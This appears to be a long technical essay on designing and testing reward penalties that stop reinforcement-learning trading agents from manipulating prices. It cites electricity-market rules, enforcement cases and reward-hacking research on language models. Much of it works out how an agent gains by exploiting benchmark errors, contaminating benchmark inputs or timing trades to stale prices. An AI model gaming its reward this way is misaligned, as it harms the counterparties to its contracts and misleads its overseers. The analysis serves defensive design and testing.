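*Ponzi Funds* (2024) separates the same self-inflated part of investment funds' returns from the rest. According to the paper, investors cannot tell the two apart, so they put more money into funds whose purchases raised the prices of their own holdings, and the funds use the new money for further purchases. A training procedure that rewards profit at market prices would similarly reinforce such purchases.

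The accounting proposal would not stop the manipulator by itself, because the contracts pay out in cash without being sold. Liquidation value also differs from the price benchmark, because Caccioli and colleagues discount for the impact of a future sale, while revaluation removes the impact of orders the agent has already sent. If buying 5,000 shares raised the price from $100 to $110 and their sale follows the square-root law, the average sale price is $110 − ⅔ × $10 = $103.33, while the benchmark is $100.

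### A similar rule in electricity markets

PJM Interconnection, an American grid operator, has had a rule since 2000 that strips traders of gains on linked contracts. These contracts pay the difference between the day-ahead electricity prices at two places. Traders can also make "virtual" trades, buying electricity in the day-ahead market and selling the same quantity in the real-time market, or the reverse. *Application of the PJM FTR Forfeiture Rule to Virtual Transactions* (Bresler, 2015) describes how traders prompted the rule by acquiring contracts on paths that were never congested, then using virtual trades to create congestion in the day-ahead market, which made the contracts pay.

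The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves PJM's rules. According to FERC's *Order on Remand* (2024), a trader forfeits gains on a contract only if the trader's virtual trades

1. account for a large enough flow across a bottleneck in the grid, generally more than 10% of its limit,
2. push in the direction that makes the contract more valuable, and
3. leave the day-ahead price difference larger than the real-time one.

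The trader then loses the value the bottleneck added to the contract in that hour, up to the contract's profit. Under the third condition, the real-time price serves as a later check on the day-ahead price, so a trader who brings the two closer together keeps the whole gain. Shares have no price a day later that everyone accepts as better.

PJM's experience also shows that a threshold can be too low. An earlier version of the rule applied when virtual trades raised a contract's value by as little as one cent. FERC rejected it in 2021 because it penalised "de minimis, incidental effects", according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *XO Energy MA, LP v. FERC* (2023). XO Energy, a trading firm, told FERC that in 2019 it had forfeited $4.3 million while its gross revenue from the contracts was $1.4 million.

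XO Energy also argued that a trader cannot be manipulating the market if its virtual trades lose more than its contracts earn. The court ordered FERC to answer this argument, and FERC gave the example of a trader who loses $1,000 on virtual trades to shrink a loss on a contract by $2,000. The contract still loses money, but the trader is $1,000 better off. Revaluing the contract at a price benchmark removes the $2,000 benefit from the reward whether the contract ends in profit or loss, but revaluing only profitable positions would leave it in.

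### What revaluation needs and what it misses

Revaluation works only if the designer knows about every linked holding. Suppose another part of the firm holds 4,000 of the manipulator's 10,000 contracts, and the reward includes the gains on those contracts without revaluing them. The manipulator then does best by buying 2,000 shares, which lifts the close to $104 and earns $8,000.

The designer also has to decide which holdings count as linked. Contracts that pay cash are the clearest case. *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation* (2009) finds that holding them can induce manipulation when trades permanently move the share price. *Pricing and Hedging Financial Derivatives in Merger&Acquisition Deals with Price Impact* (2026) finds them more exposed than contracts that deliver the shares themselves. A broker who owes cash buys shares as a hedge and has to sell them at settlement, while one who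 owes shares can hand them over. The paper notes that earlier work argued the opposite and that the question remains open, so a designer should not exempt contracts merely because they settle in shares.

Some manipulation leaves no holdings to revalue. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained, for example, began and ended with no shares. Suppose permanent impact follows the square root of each trade's size, as in the earlier example, where ten purchases of 500 shares raised the price to $131.62. If every trade takes place at the price it produces, an agent pays an average of $117.39 a share, sells all 5,000 shares in one trade at $121.62 each, and earns about $21,000.

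The designer can turn this profit into a loss of about $87,000 by crediting the sale at the benchmark of $100. But the purchases must still count at the prices the agent paid. If they also counted at $100, an informed trader would bear no cost for its price impact, and the reward would encourage it to buy without limit.

A manipulator can also profit by forcing others to trade. In *Optimal attacks*, Nicolai and Risteska describe a trader who moves a price that determines how much collateral other investors must post or how large their positions may be, then profits by trading against those investors when the move forces them to trade. Crediting the manipulator's sales at a benchmark price would remove part of this profit from the reward if the benchmark also excluded the forced trades, which requires a model of how the other investors respond.

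Finally, revaluation does not penalize harm that brings the agent no gain. When the pension fund buys its 5,000 shares in the closing auction, anyone who has to pay out on 10,000 contracts loses $100,000. The fund has no contracts, so revaluation gives it no penalty, but a designer may still want the agent to avoid such a large disturbance.

### Choosing the form, weight and timing

The table compares the forms of the penalty. The purchase figures are calculated with an exact benchmark. The last column is calculated with a benchmark error of 20 basis points, for an agent that holds no contracts and does not trade.

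| Form | Manipulator buys | Informed trader buys | Idle agent's average daily charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 5,000 | 1,500 | $0 |
| Squared gap, weight 500 | 2,500 | 750 | $20 |
| Absolute gap, weight 10,000 | 0 | 0 | About $1,600 |
| Absolute gap above $1, weight 10,000 | 500 | 500 | Almost $0 |
| Contracts valued at the benchmark | 0 | 1,500 | $0 |

If the designer knows the agent's contracts, revaluation is the natural starting point. A charge on large gaps can be a backup against unknown holdings and harm to others. With a threshold of $3 and a weight of 10,000, this charge would not affect the informed trader's usual purchase, but it would limit a manipulator with 10,000 undisclosed contracts to 1,500 shares. It would charge the pension fund $70,000 for buying everything in one auction, giving the fund a strong reason to spread the purchase over the day. The threshold should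 be several times the typical benchmark error, so $3 would be too low for a benchmark that is usually wrong by $1.

The weight of the backup should be at least the largest number of contracts the agent might plausibly gain from. The backup also has to be in the same units as the profit. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* uses a reward that divides trading profit by recent volatility but leaves the penalty undivided. If a designer penalized the absolute gap this way, a weight of 5,000 would match the manipulator's 10,000 contracts when volatility is $2. When volatility is $1, profit would count twice as much, and the manipulator's best purchase would be 2,500 shares. Dividing both terms by volatility avoids this problem.

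Artificial price matters most when the contracts pay out. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025) identifies the period just before expiry as when a trader with leftover options is likely to push the share price. If impact halves every hour, raising the close by $10 takes 5,000 shares in the closing auction but 20,000 two hours earlier. The measurement still has to include earlier orders whose effects last until the close, because if the baseline resets at each step, the agent can reduce its penalty by splitting its purchase.

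Some contracts settle on an average price. If buying 5,000 shares halfway through the averaging period raises the price by $10 for the remaining half, the average rises by $5. The designer should use this $5 rise to revalue the contracts.

The reward should subtract the charge at the same step as it adds the gain. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step. A charge that arrives 100 steps after the gain then counts for only 37% of its full amount, so a penalty weight of 10,000 has the effect of one of 3,660, and the manipulator buys about 3,170 shares.

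It is harder to choose when to value shares that the agent still holds at the end of a practice run. If the run ends at the close, valuing the informed trader's 1,500 shares at the $100 benchmark records a loss of $4,500 on a purchase that will earn $4,500. Valuing shares at the observed price hides the manipulator's loss, because the 5,000 shares bought at $110 appear to be worth $110. A price from several days later is fairer to both, since the temporary impact may have faded and the news may have arrived by then. But that price also includes unrelated changes, so the agent needs more practice runs to learn from it.

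## How a learning agent profits from errors in the benchmark

The penalties in the previous section work as calculated only if the benchmark is exact. When it contains errors, an agent can raise its reward by trading where the errors favour it. The agent doesn't have to understand the benchmark, or even receive it as an input, because training reinforces whatever orders came before a high reward.

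### Wrong impact estimates

Suppose the designer values the manipulator's 10,000 contracts at a benchmark equal to the observed price minus modelled impact. The model underestimates impact by 20%. Buying 1,000 shares raises the close from $100 to $102, but the model subtracts only $1.60, so the benchmark is $100.40 instead of $100. The extra $0.40 per contract adds $4,000 to the agent's reward. The shares lose $2,000, so the agent earns $2,000 more than if it had done nothing.

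If the model overestimates impact by 20%, the agent sells 1,000 shares. The close falls to $98, the model adds back $2.40, and the benchmark is again $100.40. The reward again rises by $2,000, although the firm has lost $20,000 on its contracts and $2,000 on the shares. Under the absolute-gap charge, an overestimate stopped the manipulator, but under revaluation the agent can exploit errors in either direction. Revaluation compensates the agent for pushing the price against its own contracts, and an overestimate makes that compensation too large.

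In general, let H be the number of contracts, k the impact per share, and e the fraction of real impact that the model misses (0.2 for the underestimate, −0.2 for the overestimate). Buying q shares raises the benchmark by e × k × q, so the change in reward is

H × e × k × q − k × q².

This is largest at q = eH/2, where it equals

H² × k × e² / 4.

Because e is squared, errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If e averages zero but varies from one settlement to the next with variance s², an agent that knows e each time earns H² × k × s² / 4 on average. An agent that cannot predict e does best not to push, since its expected gain on the contracts is zero and its loss on the shares is certain. An agent whose forecasts explain a tenth of the variance earns a tenth of the full amount.

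For example, suppose quiet and busy markets are equally common, real impact is $0.003 per share in a quiet market and $0.001 in a busy one, and the model always uses the correct average of $0.002.

| Market | Agent's best trade | Close | Benchmark | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Buys 1,667 shares | $105 | $101.67 | $8,333 |
| Busy | Sells 5,000 shares | $95 | $105 | $25,000 |

An agent that can tell quiet markets from busy ones by trading volume alone gains an average of $16,667 per settlement from the model's errors, even though the model is right on average.

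Statistical estimates can also err mostly in one direction. Tsaknaki and colleagues found that their estimates of the impact exponent were usually too high. With too high an exponent, a model fitted to small orders overstates the impact of large ones, so revaluation using that model would reward large sales. The agent might discover this before the designer does, since the learner in those experiments needed less data than the impact estimator at medium volatility.

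Given the formula q = eH/2, the agent's records should show its purchases growing in proportion to its contracts. A slope of 0.1 shares per contract would point to an error of 20%. The reward will also diverge from the money in the account, most obviously when the agent pushes the price against its own contracts.

Halving the error removes three quarters of the gain, but estimating the impact that precisely takes four times as many orders. Halving the number of contracts the agent may hold has the same effect and requires no data. Fitting separate coefficients for quiet and busy markets would remove the gain in the table, but would leave fewer orders for each estimate.

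### Trading towards the benchmark

A benchmark built from comparable assets is usually a little above or below the market price even when the agent does nothing. Suppose the share trades at $101, which is also its value, and the benchmark is $100 by chance. If the charge is 500 times the squared gap between price and benchmark, an idle agent pays $500. If it sells 250 shares, the price falls to $100.50 and the charge falls to $125. The sale costs another $125 in price impact, so selling halves the agent's total cost to $250.

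The agent had no contracts and no information, yet it moved the price halfway to the designer's estimate. With a weight of 4,500, it would move the price 90 cents of the one-dollar gap. An absolute-gap charge with a weight of 10,000 would make it sell 500 shares and close the whole gap. If ten agents shared the benchmark and each faced the squared charge at a weight of 500, together they would move the price by about 65 cents. A model meant to estimate the market price would then help set it. If the extra dollar came from good news about the company, the agents would be selling shares below their value and keeping the price from fully reflecting the news.

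This behaviour makes the benchmark look more accurate than it is, since the typical gap between it and the market price falls from a dollar to 50 cents. A designer can find the cause in the agent's orders, because the gap just before each order predicts the order. In this example, the agent sells 250 shares for every dollar by which the price exceeds the benchmark.

The subtraction method avoids the problem, since an agent that sends no orders has no gap to close. Revaluation does too, because pushing the share price towards a benchmark that depends on other assets doesn't change the contracts' value in the reward. A designer who wants to penalize a gap measured from comparable assets can limit the penalty to the amount by which the agent widens the gap, and give no credit for narrowing a gap that existed before the agent's first order. The starting gap has to stay fixed for the whole series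 of orders, or the agent can reduce the penalty by splitting them.

### Contaminating the inputs

Such a benchmark removes the agent's reason to push up the share's price but gives it a reason to push up the price of the comparable asset. Suppose the benchmark moves one for one with a second share, which has the same price impact. The manipulator buys 5,000 of those shares and raises the benchmark by $10. As in the original manipulation, the reward credits its contracts with $100,000 and deducts $50,000 for the shares. But the real contracts still pay the price of the first share, so the firm gains nothing on them and loses $50,000 on the shares.

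Adding more inputs to the benchmark makes this less profitable. With ten comparable shares, each a tenth of the benchmark, the agent can still push all ten, but its best reward falls from $50,000 to $5,000. Using a heavily traded input also helps. If each unit bought moves the input's price only a hundredth as much, the agent's best reward is $500. The designer could ban the agent from trading the inputs, or subtract the agent's modelled impact from their prices as well. But the impact model can be wrong about the inputs too, and a 20% error there is again worth $2,000 to the agent.

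An agent can also distort the historical data behind a benchmark. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes a case from a New England electricity programme that paid large customers to use less grid power during peak demand. The grid operator measured each reduction against a baseline of the customer's normal use. The Rumford paper mill in Maine usually generated nearly all its own electricity. During the five days that set its baseline, it cut generation by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid, at an extra cost of $120,000. It then resumed its usual generation and claimed the difference as a reduction.

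The rules left the baseline unchanged on days when the operator accepted a customer's offer to reduce its use. The mill made an offer every working day, nearly always at the minimum price, so its baseline stayed too high for over six months. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that consumers had paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened. The mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud.

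The problem may extend beyond one mill. In *Money for Nothing?*, Chen and Kleit (2016) found that baselines in such programmes could be systematically higher than customers' estimated use, especially for experienced participants. They think manipulation is the likely reason and warn that baselines may become less reliable over time.

A price-impact model has the same weakness if the designer refits it on the agent's own orders. In the earlier example of quiet and busy markets, if the agent trades only in busy markets before the refit, the new coefficient will be $0.001, which is correct for the orders in the sample. At the next settlement in a quiet market, the model underestimates the real impact by two thirds. The agent buys 3,333 shares, raises the closing price by $10 and gains $33,333, four times as much as it could have gained in a quiet market before the refit.

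A consultant planned this for the mill, but a learning agent will find such a plan only if its reward during training includes the later gain. If practice runs end before the refit, the reward doesn't include it. If they continue but the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, a gain 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its value. Deliberate contamination of this kind is therefore less likely than the trade in the comparable share, which pays at the same settlement. But an agent may concentrate on busy markets for other reasons, and the refitted coefficient will still be wrong for quiet markets.

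The designer can find the distortion by comparing the agent's behaviour on days whose data go into the model with its behaviour on other days. This comparison would have revealed the mill's generation. A better precaution is to fit the model only to orders the agent did not choose, such as those from the random experiments described earlier, or to data from before the agent started trading.

### Choosing where the benchmark is blind or slow

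An agent can also leave the benchmark alone and trade where it works badly, for example by choosing the time of day. Hey and colleagues fitted an impact model to about 190,000 of CFM's orders for futures contracts, which took 2.5 hours on average. Impact most plausibly faded over a fifth of a day. Making this time ten times longer or shorter reduced the model's R², the share of price variation it explained, by less than 2%. Making impact linear, instead of using their fitted exponent of 0.48, reduced it by 50%. The data therefore provide strong evidence about the shape of impact but very little about how long it lasts.

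Suppose the designer's model of the example market assumes that price impact decays with a time constant of a fifth of a day, but the true time constant is two days. Half a day after a purchase, the model predicts that 8% of the impact remains, when 78% actually does. The model is exact for purchases in the closing auction, so the agent has no reason to trade there. Instead, it buys 3,483 shares half a day earlier, which raises the close by $5.42. The model attributes only 57 cents of this to the agent, so the reward rises by about $24,300. That is nearly half the gain from the original manipulation, even though the error hardly affects the model's statistical fit.

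The agent can also exploit the benchmark with orders that never trade, because many impact models count only trades. Suppose the agent can raise the close by $4 with bids that nobody accepts. The benchmark then rises to $104, and the contracts gain $40,000 in the reward even though the agent buys no shares. Adding a charge for purchases may therefore shift the agent from purchases to bids.

A slow benchmark can even reward manipulation, as the opening-price baseline did. Suppose the index of comparable companies falls by 1% just before the close and the share falls to $98.80, but the benchmark still uses the old index and stays at $100. With an absolute-gap weight of 10,000, a manipulator that buys 600 shares to push the price back to $100 avoids a $12,000 charge and gains $12,000 on its contracts, but loses only $720 on the shares. Revaluation is also vulnerable if the agent can buy more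 contracts, because each one costs $98.80 in the market and immediately counts as $100 in the reward.

Human traders and their algorithms already look for stale prices of this kind. A dark pool is a trading venue that hides its orders and takes its prices from another market. When that market moves, the dark pool may briefly keep trading at the old price. *Sharks in the dark* (Aquilina, Foley and colleagues, 2023) used regulatory records of trading in 114 British shares in 2014 and 2015. At least 4% of dark trades took place at stale prices, costing the losing side an average of 2.4 basis points. High-frequency traders, firms that trade automatically at very high speed, were on the gaining side 96% to 99% of the time. Their own incoming orders set off 83% of the stale trades, so this was not usually luck.

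The total cost was small, about £4.2 million in 2014 across all British dark pools, but the pattern is what one would expect from traders who time their trades. The designer can check an agent for the same pattern by recomputing past benchmarks with the data that arrived later. If the corrections are mostly against the agent when it traded, but not at other times, the agent is probably selecting favourable errors.

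Aquilina and colleagues found that dark pools reduced the problem by matching orders at random moments or in frequent auctions, so that fast traders could not pick a moment when the price was out of date. A designer could likewise measure the gap at a random moment in the last few minutes of trading. For delays in the data, it is simpler to wait ten minutes and then calculate the charge using the index's value at the close. Waiting doesn't help if the comparable asset itself had not traded for ten minutes.

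### What happens when a program optimises a noisy measure

These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, and three of its categories are useful here. The regressional effect comes from choosing the highest scores, which tend to contain favourable errors. The extremal effect appears when optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer correlates with the goal, such as orders much larger than any the designer used to fit the model. In the adversarial effect, somebody deliberately games the measure, as the paper mill did.

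The regressional effect grows slowly with the number of errors the agent can choose from. If benchmark errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 cents, the most favourable error averages 31 cents out of 10, 50 cents out of 100, and 65 cents out of 1,000. An agent that can see the errors and choose when to trade gains these amounts on average.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error, and shows that the effect of choosing a higher score depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, a higher score still tends to bring more of the goal. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, a higher score brings less of the goal among the top scores. A benchmark from comparable assets may have errors of this second kind, since it is off by a few cents on most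 days and by several dollars when there is news about the company. An agent looking for the largest errors would then trade mainly on news days.

Experiments with language models show the reversal. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question. A reward model, a second program trained to score answers, then picked the answer with the highest score. They also tried a pessimistic version, in which they trained another network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. They treated a poor reproduction as a sign that the answer was unusual and its score unreliable, and subtracted a penalty from the score. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

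| Questions | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

When answers were chosen by the score alone, a wider search eventually made them worse on all three sets, and nearly all the answers to the reasoning questions became wrong. Adding the penalty helped on all three sets, even though the researchers had trained it only on school mathematics. On the two harder sets, ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so using the score did harm there. A trading agent's training also searches through a very large number of possible orders, but it adjusts a policy gradually instead of picking the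 best of a fixed list.

More data allows more optimisation, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model in place of true human preferences and trained smaller ones on its judgements. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. In their experiments M ranged from 600 to 300,000. By the formula, this 500-fold increase raises the limit by only about 40%. If K grows faster than log M, the extra optimisation mostly exploits errors. The exact law may not hold for price impact, since its derivation assumes normally distributed rewards and data in the form of comparisons. But it supports a simple precaution, which is to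 start the agent from an ordinary trading policy and restrict how far training may move it until there is more data on impact.

None of this research fully covers an agent that changes the measure itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which established the earlier laws in this field, says it probably does not capture adversarial effects because its models were too weak to use such strategies, and it warns that the laws might fail for stronger models. In a market, an agent needs much less ability to change the measure, because buying the comparable share is just another order and the agent can learn by trial and error that this increases its reward.

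### Averaging, pessimism, hiding and delay

Averaging several benchmarks, like averaging valuation models, reduces only the errors they do not share, a limit that *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves for reward models. For J benchmarks with equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ between them, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

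(variance of one error) × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

If the agent can predict the errors, the manipulator's gain under revaluation is proportional to this variance. Four impact models with independent 20% errors would reduce the gain from $2,000 to $500. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be $1,250, and no number of models would bring it below $1,000. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four language-model evaluators and found that the four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test on mathematics questions, five evaluators overstated the quality of the chosen answers much less than single evaluators did, but the answers themselves were only slightly better.

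*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of evaluators sharing errors during training. A language model learned from the combined judgement of a panel of evaluators, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell while the panel's scores kept rising. Benchmarks that agree can also share an error. If three impact models all put the agent-free price at $100 when it is really $104, they agree just as they would if they were all correct. The designer needs outside evidence, such as a recomputed auction, to detect the error.

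Combining benchmarks of different kinds can make things worse. Suppose one benchmark subtracts a modelled impact that is 20% too low, and the other follows the comparable share. Both benchmarks start at $100, and the agent can trade both shares.

| Value given to the contracts | Manipulator's best gain |
|---|---|
| Subtraction benchmark | $2,000 |
| Comparable-share benchmark | $50,000 |
| Average of the two | $13,000 |
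| Lower of the two | About $1,900 |

Averaging the two benchmarks halves the agent's influence through each one. This cuts each gain by three quarters, but the agent can collect both gains. Using the lower of the two benchmarks forces the agent to push both at once. This rule is pessimistic because it always credits the agent with the less favourable estimate. It works less well when the benchmarks start at different values. If the comparable share puts the benchmark at $99 by chance, the agent can gain $9,500 just by lifting it back to $100.

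Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules come from one formula. If r is the uncertain reward and β sets the degree of caution, the cautious reward is

−β × log(average of exp(−r/β)).

When β is very large, this is the ordinary average, and as β approaches zero it becomes the worst case. In between, it is approximately the average minus a multiple of the variance. With a 20% underestimate of impact, a variance penalty that doubles the agent's impact cost would halve its purchase to 500 shares and its gain to $1,000, and only the worst case would stop the agent completely.

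For an ordinary trader, pessimism means assuming that impact is large. *An Offline Learning Approach to Propagator Models* (2023) calculates that underestimating impact can multiply a trader's costs by roughly the square of the error, so estimating half the real impact makes trading about four times as expensive. Hey and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the values within the margin of error that lead to more cautious trading. Under revaluation, however, assuming a large impact rewards the manipulator for selling, so the designer needs two coefficients. If real impact is between $0.0016 and $0.0024 per share, the model should subtract $0.0024 for each share bought and add back only $0.0016 for each share sold, as long as the agent's contracts gain from a higher price. Neither buying nor selling can then raise the benchmark above the agent-free price.

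This protection also penalizes informed traders who hold contracts. With 10,000 contracts and a real impact of $0.002, each share bought reduces the reward by an extra $4. An agent that knows the shares are worth $106 would buy 500 instead of 1,500. An agent with no contracts would be unaffected. A range of 20% either way is two standard errors with about 10,000 orders. With 400 orders, the range would run from zero to twice the estimate, the extra cost would be $20 a share, and almost no information would be worth trading on.

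Hiding the benchmark from the agent is easy, but it helps only with errors that change, because the agent can learn a constant 20% underestimate from its rewards without seeing the benchmark. Hiding works better against trading towards the benchmark, where the agent has to know whether the benchmark is above or below the price. If the gap is typically $1 and the squared-gap weight is 500, an agent that sees the gap saves an average of $250 a day. If it can only guess from public prices, and its guesses explain a tenth of the gap's variation, it saves $25. Under revaluation, choosing one of several benchmarks at random after each settlement works no better than averaging them, because an agent that maximises its average reward responds only to their average.

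Delayed inputs protect against contamination, since an order cannot change a price from an hour earlier. But they create the slow benchmark described above. If the index typically moves 1% in a trading day and the share moves 1.2 times as much, an hour's delay adds a typical error of 47 cents, and anyone can see its direction from the current index. Delay is therefore better suited to the impact coefficient, which changes slowly, than to the prices of comparable assets.

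Even the coefficient needs updating eventually, because the market changes and the agent moves towards trades that the old model undercharges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Refitting the model on the agent's own orders corrects it for the trades the agent has learned to make, but leaves it untested on those the agent will try next.

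## Testing a penalty before relying on it

A firm can look for such exploits before the agent trades real money. In a simulated market, the tester chooses the fundamental value and can rerun the same day without the agent's orders, so the tester knows both of the prices that can't be observed in a real market. A full test would have six steps.

1. Build a simulated market with a known fundamental value, and give the agent contracts that pay out on one of its prices.
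2. Train an agent on profit alone until it manipulates that price.
3. Train another agent in the same way, but with the penalty in its reward.
4. Re-run each simulated day without the agent's orders to find how far each agent moved the price and what it gained on its contracts.
5. Apply the penalty to an honest informed agent and to an agent that sends no orders.
6. Score the results with a second benchmark that played no part in training.

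Nobody appears to have published the whole test, but researchers have carried out several of the steps separately.

### A simulated manipulator

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a market much like the one in step 1. Ten background traders and one manipulator trade a single asset for 10,000 time steps. Each arrives about once every 200 steps and offers to buy or sell one unit. The reference price is the average price of all trades. The manipulator can hold at most 10 units of the asset, but its outside contracts are worth 40 units, so it has more to gain from moving the reference price than from trading the asset.

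The manipulator's hand-built strategy starts with the price an ordinary trader in its position would offer, then adds a fixed offset if its contracts gain from a higher reference price or subtracts the offset if they gain from a lower one. The manipulator could choose an offset of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 for an asset whose value averages 100,000. The background traders could change their strategies too. The researchers looked for equilibria, in which no trader gains by switching strategy, and ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they examined. In every market setting, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator used the 2,500 offset, or 2.5% of the average value.

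The manipulator lost money on its trades but more than made up for it on its contracts. The background traders gained because the manipulator offered them unusually good prices. The combined gains of everyone in the market also rose once the manipulator's contracts were included, so a tester who looked only at the market's traders would have recorded the manipulation as an improvement. The losses fell on the people on the other side of those contracts, who were not trading in the market.

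Shearer and Rauterberg later added strategies from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and reported the same pattern of gains and losses.

This market would need one change before it could test an honest informed agent. The fundamental value follows the rule

new value = 5% of the average + 95% of the previous value + a random shock.

If the value moves back toward its average by 5% per step, a shock loses half its size in about 14 steps. With 100 steps left, even a trader who knows today's value exactly should forecast a final value less than 1% of the way from the average to today's value. An informed agent would therefore have almost nothing to trade on until the very end of the run, and the tester could not tell whether a penalty discouraged informed trading. If the value moved back by 0.01% per step, about 37% of a shock would survive the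 whole run.

### Making sure the agent can manipulate

If the agent trained on profit alone never manipulates, the absence of manipulation by the penalised agent is no evidence that the penalty works. The market may be too hard to manipulate, or the training too short. Byrd dealt with this by first running two fixed strategies, one that spoofed and one that traded honestly. The spoofing strategy earned an average of $48,627 a day and the honest one $517, so both were profitable in that market before any agent was trained. The tester should train for longer if a hand-built manipulation makes money but the learner doesn't find it, and should change the market if no hand-built manipulation makes money.

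Random price changes can hide the opportunity, as they did at the highest volatility in the experiments by Tsaknaki and colleagues. Liquidity, the ease of trading large quantities without moving the price, can hide it too. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues tested three spoofers in nine simulated markets, which differed in how closely a market maker spaced its orders and how near it placed them to the asset's value. Each spoofer posted a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid and tried to sell one unit at a raised price. One set its selling price at a fixed distance from the asset's value, one used the best of a range of prices, and one learned its price over 2,500 practice simulations.

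Across 40,000 simulations, spoofing was on average much less profitable in the liquid markets, where the spoofers aimed for less and traded more like everyone else. An agent that passes the test in a liquid market could therefore still manipulate a thinly traded one. The simulated agent should also be as fast as the real one, because a spoofer that returns to the market too slowly risks having somebody accept its false order, especially in liquid markets.

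The test also needs simulated traders that spoofing can fool. In this study, half of the background traders use recent orders to estimate their chances of trading, and the other half ignore the order book. A spoofer's false orders work only on the first half. If all of them ignored the order book, spoofing would fail and any penalty against it would seem to work.

García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, derives conditions under which a market maker's algorithm will learn to manipulate the order book. The algorithm can post and cancel limit orders, and none of its actions is labelled as manipulation. It learns that a large sell order makes other traders expect the price to fall. They hurry to sell, which makes the algorithm's buy order more likely to trade. The conditions depend on quantities that a firm can estimate from market data,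 such as how often limit orders trade when the book is tilted towards buyers or sellers. When applied to data for six Nasdaq shares, including Apple and Tesla, the conditions implied that algorithms would learn to manipulate.

The algorithm in this model manipulates more often when its designer makes it more tolerant of holding a large inventory. If a firm tests a cautious version of an agent and then lowers its inventory penalty, it would need to repeat the test. The manipulation is profitable because it makes trades more likely, not necessarily because it changes their price, so a penalty on the price gap could miss it. The tester should record how often the agent's orders trade as well as how far prices move.

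### Fixed fines for labelled actions

Step 3 can include a simpler penalty for comparison. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues modelled a trader who moves around a small grid towards a target level of investment growth. One blocked square represents an asset that nobody wants to trade. The trader can go around it or take a manipulative action that moves it. From one square, manipulation shortens the route from the honest four steps to two.

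When every step carried a penalty of 1, manipulation was among the best actions in most squares. When the researchers raised the penalty for each manipulative action to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. If the target gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the trader discounts rewards by 5% per step, the honest route is worth 12.58, and the shorter route is worth 17.10 minus the penalty for the manipulative action that opens it. The two routes would then be equal at a penalty of 4.52, so 4.53 was just enough to cancel the benefit of arriving two steps sooner.

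They also made manipulation unreliable, so that the obstacle moved only 50% or 10% of the time. Manipulative actions were still optimal in some squares, so they recommended fines.

To deter manipulation, a fixed fine has to exceed the largest gain available. In the example market, a fine of $60,000 per manipulation would deter the trader with 10,000 contracts, which can earn at most $50,000. With 20,000 contracts, the trader could earn $200,000 by buying 10,000 shares. It would still buy all 10,000 and pay the fine, because the fine is the same however far it pushes the price.

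The larger difficulty is that the researchers labelled the manipulative actions in advance, making "buy" and "manipulative buy" separate actions in their model. In the example market, the manipulator and the pension fund send identical orders for 5,000 shares, so a fine on that order would fall on both.

### Measuring the effect of the penalty

Suppose the penalty being tested values the agent's 10,000 contracts at a benchmark whose model underestimates price impact by 20%. Based on the calculations in the earlier sections, the test would give the following results for each settlement.

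| Measure | Trained on profit alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Real effect on the close | $10 | $2 |
| Gap according to the training benchmark | $8 | $1.60 |
| Cash gain on contracts | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cash profit after losses on shares | $50,000 | $18,000 |
| Gain in the agent's reward | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Purchase by an informed agent without contracts | 1,500 | 1,500 |
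| Charge to an idle agent | $0 | $0 |

The penalty does not affect the honest agents, and it cuts the price distortion by 80%. But it cuts the firm's cash profit from manipulation by only 64%, because the first shares bought are the most profitable. The agent's reward is misleading because it shows a gain of $2,000 when the firm has made $18,000 at the expense of the counterparties to its contracts.

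The agent buys more shares when it holds more contracts, so the same 20% error would lead an agent with 50,000 contracts to buy 5,000 shares and move the close by $10. The agent with 10,000 contracts moved the close by the same amount without a penalty. The tester should therefore use the largest position the agent could hold in practice.

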